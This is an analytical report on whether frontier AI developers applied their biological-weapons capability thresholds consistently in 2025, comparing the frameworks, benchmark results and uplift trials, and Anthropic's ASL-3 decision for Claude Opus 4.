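# Did AI developers apply their danger thresholds consistently to comparably capable models?

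## What is a threshold determination, and what does it set off?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, explains how it will test its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The level of capability that calls for those safeguards is a capability threshold. A threshold determination is the developer's decision that a model has reached that level, has not reached it, or may have. The developer itself writes the threshold, runs most of the tests, and interprets the results.

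Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Three of these frameworks governed the best-documented decisions of 2025: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

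### From test to safeguard

All three companies derive their thresholds from a threat model, which describes how someone might do severe harm with a model's help and where that person would get stuck without it. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable routes, and calls that set a critical capability level (CCL).

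The next step is testing, and the companies differ over which models they test fully. Anthropic first asks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested thoroughly. A model qualifies if its performance has improved by as much as four times the training compute would bring, or if six months of improvements in getting useful work out of models have accumulated. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing unless a designated official asks for it. OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and sets in advance the scores that would suggest dangerous capability. Google DeepMind regularly runs what it calls early warning evaluations on its strongest models, and also on any model that seems to be an exceptional jump in capability.

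The developer then makes the determination and applies the safeguards it requires. Deployment safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, make a released model harder to misuse. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief could use them to remove the other protections. Anthropic keeps its ordinary ASL-2 protections for a model that stays clear of the threshold, and otherwise applies its ASL-3 protections. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. Google DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and an internal body must accept it before general release.

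Stronger safeguards burden both developers and users. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, and filters sometimes block legitimate scientists. The company making the determination therefore has an interest in the outcome.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the threshold determination. Staff write a report arguing that the model is far enough below the threshold, and the two decide whether that argument succeeds. If they want to release the model, they first share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults.

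At OpenAI, a similar report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal leaders that top management appoints. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. Management can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it. Google DeepMind listed three internal councils that might approve the response to a warning sign, but did not say who decides whether a model has reached the CCL itself.

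### Three wordings of one idea

The most consequential determinations of 2025 concerned biological weapons. Two of the three companies group these with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. The thresholds in force in mid-2025 are broken into their parts below.

| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic STEM backgrounds" | A "novice" with "a basic relevant technical background" | "A low-resourced actor" |
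| How much help | Enough to "significantly assist" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Enough to "significantly assist" with dual-use scientific protocols |
| Toward what | "Obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons" | Creating "known biological or chemical threats" | A "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
| Compared with what | "2023-level online resources" | Unlimited access to the "tools available in 2021" | Not using generative AI |

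Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote its framework in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) released new versions in September 2025 and April 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, reviewed these thresholds and those of three other members. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes them as "slight variations" on one core idea, a model that significantly helps non-experts toward a biological weapon. That is a fair description of the shared concern, but it understates how much the thresholds differ in which models would cross them.

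The thresholds differ in how much harm they require. Google DeepMind's CCL requires a mass casualty event. Anthropic's CBRN-3 does not, so a model that helped a science graduate make enough nerve agent to kill a handful of people would meet it but might well fall short of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's High threshold is somewhere in between. It specifies no number of victims, but OpenAI tracks only capabilities that could lead to "severe harm", by which it means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

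The thresholds also differ in the people they describe. Anthropic defines them by education and assumes they have funding and up to a year of time, while Google DeepMind defines them by resources. A wealthy group of amateurs clearly fits Anthropic's description but arguably not Google DeepMind's, and the reverse is true of a trained microbiologist with no money.

A threshold's wording can vary even within one document. The summary table in Anthropic's policy describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but the appendix, which holds the full definition, uses "or" instead of "and". Under the table's wording a model must help with the whole project to meet the threshold, while under the appendix's wording help with a single stage is enough.

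The three companies' comparison baselines are probably more alike than they look. All three measure a new model against a world with little or no generative AI, for good reason. If the baseline were today's tools, each new model would look like a small step beyond the last, and a developer's models could become much more capable without the developer ever recording a significant increase. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem, though it adds that a fixed year may become too rigid as the wider risk changes. Anthropic concedes that its 2023 comparison is hard to carry out in practice.

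None of this defines "significantly" or "meaningful", and whether a model crosses a threshold depends mostly on those words. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgment here, which makes comparison between companies harder. Anthropic said it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger protections but treats the list as sensitive, so an outsider cannot work out from the published sentence and a set of test scores what the determination should have been.

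### What the tests can establish

Developers can't settle whether a model is dangerous by giving it to amateurs and seeing whether they build a weapon, so they rely on proxies, which measure different things.

A rule-out test looks for a skill that any dangerous model would need. A model that lacks the skill is below the threshold, but a model that has it could be on either side. Google DeepMind uses multiple-choice biology questions in this way. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the knowledge they cover as necessary, but not sufficient, for helping someone cause severe harm. A test also can't rule out danger if it omits important ways a model could help cause harm. The same card says that one of the company's suites of hacking challenges cannot rule out serious help to human attackers, since they might get that help in phases of an attack that the suite leaves out.

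A rule-in test, by contrast, looks for a result that a model below the threshold would be unlikely to produce. The clearest design is a controlled trial that compares how novices with the model and novices with only the baseline tools perform on difficult steps. If the novices with the model do much better, that is direct evidence of uplift. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a written exercise doesn't show whether anyone could do the work in a laboratory. When automated results are inconclusive, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can request "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies and outside assessments.

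As models improve, they begin to pass the simple tests meant to rule out a dangerous capability. The developer can then no longer show that the model is below the threshold, but has not shown that it is above it either. Anthropic anticipated this, writing that there might be "a substantial period" in which a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still could not rule out the risk. It later had the same difficulty with a different threshold, for the automation of AI research. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but admitted that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like".

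Test results depend on which version of the model is tested. A model that declines to discuss pathogens will score badly on questions about them even if it knows the answers, so its low score doesn't show what an attacker could extract by getting around the refusals. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version trained not to refuse. Anthropic commits to testing models without safety training because it assumes attackers may bypass the safeguards or steal the weights. OpenAI asks for a version with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, run at its most capable settings, and still treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later achieve. Google DeepMind promised in more general terms to equip models with "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations", meaning the software and tools that let a model carry out longer tasks. It tested Deep Think, a version of Gemini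 built for extended reasoning, without the safeguards it later added.

### "Has reached", "cannot rule out" and "alert threshold reached"

Announcements about dangerous capabilities tend to blur three statements of very different strength.

A developer that says a model "has reached" a threshold believes the model can do what the threshold describes. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence is inconclusive, so the model may still be harmless. Both findings can have the same practical effect. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, its policy requires it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which is a precautionary designation. OpenAI can also choose to be cautious when in doubt, but its policy does not require it to. Its Safety Advisory Group weighs "the totality of available evidence", and if the automated test results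 stay below their preset scores, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and stop there.

"Alert threshold reached" is a weaker finding still. An alert threshold is a test result that Google DeepMind sets below the CCL to give early warning. Reaching it obliges the company to assess how close the model is to the CCL and to draw up a response plan. Most such plans involve extra safeguards, but a plan may also consist of more testing. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind judged that the model had passed the alert thresholds for both cyberattacks and CBRN. It judged that the model had not reached the CCL for cyberattacks, but could not say whether it had reached the one for CBRN.

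Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 fits none of the three phrases neatly. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, but applied it anyway. It also kept the right to remove the protections if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

### The 2025 determinations, and three ways to compare them

The decisions at issue fall between February and August 2025:

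- February: Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2, having determined that it did not need ASL-3. OpenAI left its deep research tool below High in biology, but described such models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, in words that METR quotes.
- April: OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini without treating either as High in biology.
- May: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its first model to carry those protections, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.
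- July: OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology, as a precaution.
- 1 August: Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, with the CBRN alert threshold reached and the CCL undecided. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had already reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks.
- 7 August: OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model as High in biology, again as a precaution.

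To ask whether these decisions were consistent is to ask about three separate things: the wording of the thresholds, the determinations, and the safeguards.

The companies' written thresholds describe roughly the same capability, but they differ on victims, attackers and weapons, as explained above. These differences matter only when a model meets one company's threshold but not another's. Test results are needed to determine whether any model did.

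Consistent determinations would mean that comparably capable models got the same verdict. This is fairly straightforward to check within one company. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against the same sentence in the same policy, so a different verdict would require a difference in the models or in the evidence about them. Comparisons between companies are harder. If OpenAI left o3 below its High threshold and Anthropic could not rule out that a similarly capable model had crossed its own, the cause might be the wording of the thresholds, the tests, or how much uncertainty each company accepted.

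Safeguards would be consistent if models with the same threshold determination got comparable protection. But each company designed its own package of safeguards, such as "ASL-3" or "High", so two models with equivalent labels may not be equally hard to misuse or steal. Developers also sometimes add safeguards before they reach a determination. Claude Opus 4 and Deep Think were both released with additional protections while their developers were still undecided about the threshold, so a count of models officially found to be dangerous would omit both.

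## Which 2025 models were comparably capable, and how can one tell?

The comparison group is seven models released between March and August 2025: OpenAI's o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5; Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4; and xAI's Grok 4. Two models count as comparably capable if they score close together on the same tests, under similar conditions, at about the same time. The public evidence is good enough to tell roughly which of the seven were comparable in general ability, but it is much thinner for biology, because each developer mostly tested its own models in its own way.

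### General ability

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single number. The index links easy benchmarks to hard ones, so it can still separate strong models that all get nearly full marks on the easy ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index uses nearly 40 benchmarks, and its scale is set by convention at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 for GPT-5.

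METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a narrower measure, the length of task a model can handle. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on two-hour tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

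The table below shows these two measures alongside the scores that Google DeepMind published with Deep Think for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. Most of the time horizons come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which has estimates for an original set of 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. Dashes mark missing values.

| Model | Release in 2025 | ECI (90% interval) | Horizon in minutes, original tasks | Horizon in minutes, revised tasks | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools |
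|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 94 | 121 | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | 86 | 101 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 5 June | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | 40 | – | 21.6% |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | 109 | – | 25.4% |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | – | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August | – | – | – | 34.8% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 150 (by definition) | 138 | 214 | – |

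In this group, o3 and Grok 4 are the most closely matched. They came out twelve weeks apart, their index values are almost identical, and neither is far ahead on the other measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro is about a point behind them on the index, well within the margin of error. Epoch AI lists three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March, May and June 2025, with scores of 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8, so a statement about the model needs to give the version's date.

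Claude Opus 4 has the lowest index value of the five models that have one, and the top of its interval is below the bottom of o3's. The best score on the index was rising by about 14 points a year in this period, so the four-point gap between the two models equals roughly three and a half months of progress. Their time horizons are much closer, with intervals of 48 to 165 minutes for o3 and 44 to 144 for Claude Opus 4 on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4 therefore seems somewhat weaker than o3 at answering hard questions and about as good at software work, so greater general ability can't explain why Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 more heavily than OpenAI protected o3.

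GPT-5 was more capable than o3. It scored three points higher on the index, which equals about two and a half months of progress, and its time horizon on the revised tasks is nearly twice as long, although the confidence intervals overlap.

The measures sometimes rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher than Claude Opus 4 on the index but has less than half its time horizon. Answering difficult questions is evidently a different skill from working through a long task alone, and an attacker might want a model with either skill.

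Small differences in time horizon mean little. When METR moved to new testing software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, a change twice as large as the gap between o3 and Claude Opus 4. On the revised tasks, the two setups gave nearly equal results, 116 and 119 minutes. METR also corrected a statistical error in 2026. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

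### How far ahead was Deep Think?

Neither the index nor the time horizons include Deep Think, so the best evidence is the comparison that Google DeepMind published at its release. On Humanity's Last Exam, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 fall within about five percentage points of one another, and Deep Think is more than nine points above the best of them. It also leads on the three other tests:

| Test | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | Deep Think |
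|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.9% | 88.0% | 91.7% | 99.2% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 16.7% | 31.6% | 21.4% | 60.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 72.0% | 74.2% | 79.0% | 87.6% |

These figures support treating o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 as comparable and Deep Think as stronger. The AIME scores add little because all four models are near the top of the scale. The Olympiad scores separate the models best, but Deep Think's score comes from single attempts, while the other three models' scores come from the best of 32 attempts. That favoured the other three, so Deep Think's true lead may be wider than the scores show.

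However, a single attempt by Deep Think takes more computation than an ordinary reply, because the model is designed to pursue several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. A user who asked Gemini 2.5 Pro the same question many times, and could recognise a good answer, might make up part of the difference.

Deep Think's lead also depended on the subject. Google DeepMind found it about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro at a set of machine-learning research tasks, and did not consider its progress on autonomous hacking challenges substantial. So the two models were comparable in some areas that safety frameworks cover but far apart in mathematics.

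### Why general scores do not settle the question for biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, with index values of 143.0 and 142.3 and largely overlapping intervals. It gave them different protections because their results differed clearly enough on its biology tests, which included a trial in which people used the models to help plan how to acquire a bioweapon. An outsider with only the index values would have expected the same determination for both models.

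The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is probably the most relevant public biology test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure how well a model can work out what went wrong in a complicated virology experiment. Many questions include an image as well as text, and the question writers aimed for practical problems whose answers are not on the internet. Much of the test concerns tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers pick up from experience and seldom write down.

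In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) judged the VCT much more informative than the two other public benchmarks that developers use most. One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions that reminded them of a science quiz. Some questions in the other, LAB-Bench, require the model to find an error that the test's designers put into a published protocol, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

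All three companies used SecureBio's virology questions, but in different versions, so the VCT is not a good basis for comparing their models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Multiple-select: the model must choose every correct answer and no wrong one | 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions, multiple-choice | Single-choice questions from an earlier version |
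| Point of comparison | Expert average of 22.1% | "Average human baseline" of 40% | Earlier Gemini models |
| Result | Claude Opus 4 slightly above Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly below it, all above the experts | ChatGPT agent no higher than earlier models, all above the human baseline | Deep Think above the next best Gemini model |

The gap between 22.1% and 40% does not mean that OpenAI's human testers were better virologists, because test format also affects scores. In a multiple-select test, one mistake loses the whole question, so someone who knows the subject well can still score low. For example, if a question contains five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74 to the fifth power, or about 22%, assuming the judgments are independent. Random answers would get about 3% of such questions right, compared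 with 20% in a single-choice test with five options.

The human groups may also differ. The 22.1% is the average for virologists who answered questions in their own specialities with internet access. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives no comparable description of the people on whom the 40% is based.

Each company's results can therefore show whether its new model beat its old ones. Across companies, one can compare only whether each model beat the human average on its developer's version of the test, which is a low standard. GPT-4o, a May 2024 model that is 18 points below o3 on the Epoch index, beat the average on OpenAI's version. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released under its ordinary protections, did so on Anthropic's. Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer help it judge whether its models had reached the threshold.

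Published results on LAB-Bench's protocol questions are even easier to misread. They don't show that Claude Opus 4 was a better laboratory troubleshooter than ChatGPT agent, because Anthropic and OpenAI used different versions of the test. Anthropic used the original multiple-choice questions, on which Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them so that the model had to produce the answer itself, which is harder, and recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to set a new baseline. ChatGPT agent, the best of the OpenAI models tested, fell short of the median expert's 42% on that version.

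Benchmarks like these are also the easiest evidence to compare. Ho and Berg estimated that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The rest included expert interviews with the models, private questions and trials with human participants. Outsiders usually know too little about how these worked to say what a result would mean for another company's model.

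### Conditions that change a score

Even when two developers use the same questions, how they run the test can change the scores by more than the difference between the models.

Internet access is one such choice. A model that finds the answer to a test question online can score higher without working through the problem, which OpenAI treats as contamination. This can move a score across a nearby threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3, with browsing and without refusals, had scored 43% on the rewritten protocol questions, just above the median expert. By July, after more work to remove contamination, OpenAI reported a score for o3 below that median.

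Results without browsing show more about what the model itself can work out, but they may not be the better guide to danger. Attackers have the internet too, and it makes little difference to them whether a model worked out a correct protocol or found it in an obscure paper. For a product built around searching, such as ChatGPT agent, a test without browsing leaves out much of what the product adds.

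On one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, the finished Claude models did better than the helpful-only ones, though one would expect a helpful-only model to score at least as well. On another, Anthropic reported the highest result from several snapshots of each model from different stages of development. Google DeepMind tested a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt and serving setup, but did not think this affected its assessment.

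The number of attempts can affect a model's score more than the choice of model. On SecureBio's "creative biology" questions, which are about engineering harmless organisms, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37. When Anthropic instead counted the best of 30 answers to each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.74, which is far above Opus 4's average.

Anthropic considered the average more realistic, since an attacker could not know which of the 30 answers was right. That argument is sound for questions whose answers are hard to check, but much weaker for hacking, where an attacker can see at once whether a break-in has worked. Anthropic also did not apply it everywhere, since its published scores for the long virology tasks are the best of five attempts.

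Developers let models try each hacking challenge more than once, but they allow different numbers of tries. OpenAI gave its models 12 tries at each challenge, while Google DeepMind gave Deep Think 50 at the hardest challenges in one of its suites. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent try would have a 46% chance of solving a challenge within 12 tries and a 92% chance within 50.

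Tests also change over time. OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges between the releases of o3 and ChatGPT agent, and its models scored roughly 30 to 50% lower on the new set. If OpenAI had not rerun o3 on the new challenges, a reader comparing the two published reports would have concluded that ChatGPT agent was a much weaker hacker. On the new set, the two performed about equally well. Comparing models from different companies would require running them on the same tests, but each company controls access to its own helpful-only models and keeps many of its tests private.

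Finally, some determinations concern products and others concern models. ChatGPT agent combines a model from the same family as o3 with a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to other services. OpenAI applied its High designation to "this launch", which included the tools. Comparing ChatGPT agent with Claude Opus 4 is fair only if Claude Opus 4 also has a good set of tools.

A product can also change while someone is testing it. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent through the ordinary ChatGPT platform. Partway through, the agent stopped running long chains of searches and calculations and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored below o3 on two sets of questions, one about dangerous human pathogens and one about general laboratory work. The lower scores probably reflect the change in the product more than any lack of ability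 in the model.

### Tests by outside bodies

An independent organisation that gave every developer's models the same test under the same conditions would avoid most of these difficulties. METR does this for software tasks. In biology, Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that such comparisons existed but were less frequent than the developers' own tests. The UK AI Security Institute assessed five large language models from major developers in May 2024, before any of the seven models here came out. RAND, a research organisation, had covered more than 30 models across several analyses. In two of the outside evaluations Ho and Berg considered, the evaluators did not name the models, so readers could not connect the results with any developer's determination.

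Ho and Berg suggested two reasons for the shortage. Outside testers may not get the newest models before release, and it is easier for developers to run tests in-house than to coordinate with someone else. As an example of the resulting gap, they cited o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model they considered broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Nobody knew how it would have performed in Anthropic's trial with human participants.

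Secrecy also makes models harder to compare. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks, but Anthropic does not publish the results, and the agency gives the company only high-level findings. Google DeepMind summarised its outside testers' interim conclusions on Deep Think but did not name the testers or give scores.

SecureBio's evaluation of ChatGPT agent is more detailed than most, and it compares two models in the group, though both come from OpenAI. SecureBio chose 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that it always got right. ChatGPT agent performed much the same as o3, answering the easy questions and failing the hard ones. SecureBio then gave it ten questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature, taken from a harder test called World-Class Biology. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly,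 while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

The second result probably exaggerates the difference. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 typically answered wrongly, so o3 was bound to do badly, and an equally capable model with slightly different gaps in its knowledge could have done better. Ten questions is also a very small sample. Still, SecureBio saw the same pattern elsewhere in its testing. ChatGPT agent did better than o3 on tasks that required gathering and analysing several sources, and roughly matched it on other tasks. SecureBio thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

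## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 and not to Claude Sonnet 4?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections. It had concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold but could not rule out that Opus 4 was above it. Opus 4 did better than Sonnet 4 on the tests that mattered most, but the limits Anthropic published for those tests are not enough on their own to determine either decision.

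### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the final test results. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, had stayed below the ASL-3 threshold but had improved on tasks meant to stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic then resolved to put stronger protections on its "next, most advanced model", even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. That model was Opus 4, so the plan did not cover Sonnet 4. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready in time and to get practice in running them.

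The tests still had to determine whether Anthropic could rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, the Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second internal team wrote a critique of it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The testers examined several snapshots of each model from different points in training, and the final report included all the scores. For both models, the testers ruled out ASL-4, the next level up, which concerns help to state weapons programmes.

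Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME why the company applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, but it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

Anthropic was less clear about whether it had to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. In its announcement, it wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But the same policy required ASL-3 if Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic also set a weaker condition for later removing the protections, requiring only that Opus 4 had not "surpassed" the threshold, not that it was well below it.

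### The acquisition-planning trial

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which Anthropic recruited outsiders through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, including its extended reasoning and research tools, but received no hints on how to use them. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

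| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Uplift here is the assisted group's score divided by the control group's. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Both models were within the acceptable range. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 on this test but judged Opus 4 "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

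That was a reasonable reading of a small trial. With the control group averaging 25%, an uplift of 2.8× would have required a score of 70%, and the Opus 4 group was only seven points short. The control group's average was also uncertain. If its true value were 20%, well within the stated margin, the uplift from Opus 4 would be about 3.2×. Sonnet 4 would need a larger error to reach 2.8×, with a true control average of 15%.

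Anthropic also had no result for the released version of Sonnet 4 in the test closest to the threat it cared about. It ran that trial with an earlier snapshot, which it thought was probably less capable than the final model. It planned more testing but did not expect this to change the determination.

It is also unclear how far the trial's results apply to real attacks. Every plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. A written plan doesn't test laboratory skill, access to materials or persistence, and Anthropic considered such trials substantially weaker evidence than real-world performance. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no measurable advantage. But both groups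 did surprisingly well, which suggests that inexperience in the laboratory may be less of an obstacle than many people assume. The pilot was too small, and its procedures too simple, to be strong evidence either way.

### An upper line that no model could reach

Three weeks after the release, Ho and Berg pointed out a more basic problem with the trial's two thresholds. The threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times the control group's score of 25%, which is 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, so the scale might extend past 100%. If it doesn't, the greatest possible uplift was 4×, and even a perfect plan from every participant would have fallen short of the threshold.

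Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining it. Ho and Berg suggested that it might mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score:

raw uplift = (assisted score − control score) / assisted score

Under this definition the two criteria are the same, because an assisted score five times the control score always gives an uplift of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. Ho and Berg thought it more natural to subtract the control score from the assisted score, but then the assisted group would need to score 105%, which is the control group's 25% plus 80 points. Opus 4's raw uplift was about 0.60 under the ratio definition and 0.38 by subtraction.

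A 5× threshold can be reached only if the control group averages 20% or less. Anthropic may have expected an average that low when it chose the number. The control group scored higher, so the trial could show that a model was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed it.

Ho and Berg nevertheless found the ASL-3 decision largely justified. They did not think the existing tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but the tests made it plausible enough that no one could rule it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, was harsher, and called the trial's thresholds "absurd" in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

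Critics could check Anthropic's arithmetic only because Anthropic had published it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers but lists a trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

### The other biology tests

Anthropic also used several cheaper tests. Of those with published numerical limits, the ones most relevant to the two decisions are below, with both models' scores.

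| Test | Anthropic's limits | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 72.0% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

In the long-form virology tasks, a model works as an agent and must complete every part of a many-step process accurately. A score between 50% and 80% calls for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored above 80% on the first task and between 50% and 80% on the second. Sonnet 4 scored between 50% and 80% on both.

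Neither determination fits well with the results on these tasks. A score above 80% was supposed to be evidence that a model had reached the threshold, yet Anthropic said only that Opus 4's results increased its concern. Anthropic's stated aim for Sonnet 4 was to rule ASL-3 out, but the model did not meet the criterion for that on either task. Anthropic instead noted that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold", which is true but does not rule ASL-3 out.

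Anthropic had further evidence of the kind a middle-zone score calls for. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days questioning the models, with and without their safety training, to find out how much they could help an attacker. The test had no numerical limit, and the experts had to judge whether releasing each model without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase risk. They found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly worse than Opus 4. Both models still made errors that would have made many attackers fail. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested".

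Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored the same on the knowledge questions, each beating the experts on 17 of the 33. Sonnet 3.7 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered 17 well below the level of concern, but warned that human grading made the scores unreliable.

The limit of 27 is strange in any case, and Stein-Perlman counted it among the absurd limits. CBRN-3 concerns help for people with a basic scientific education. A novice could gain a great deal from a model that outperforms specialists with doctorates on half the questions, so it is hard to see why the model should have to match them on four-fifths before it raises concern.

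Both models also passed the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had set as its limit, but so had Sonnet 3.7. On general laboratory questions, Opus 4 reached the human level in three of four categories and Sonnet 4 came close. Stein-Perlman noted that when Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it dismissed this second test as too easy to be used to clear a model, but it did not repeat the warning for Claude 4.

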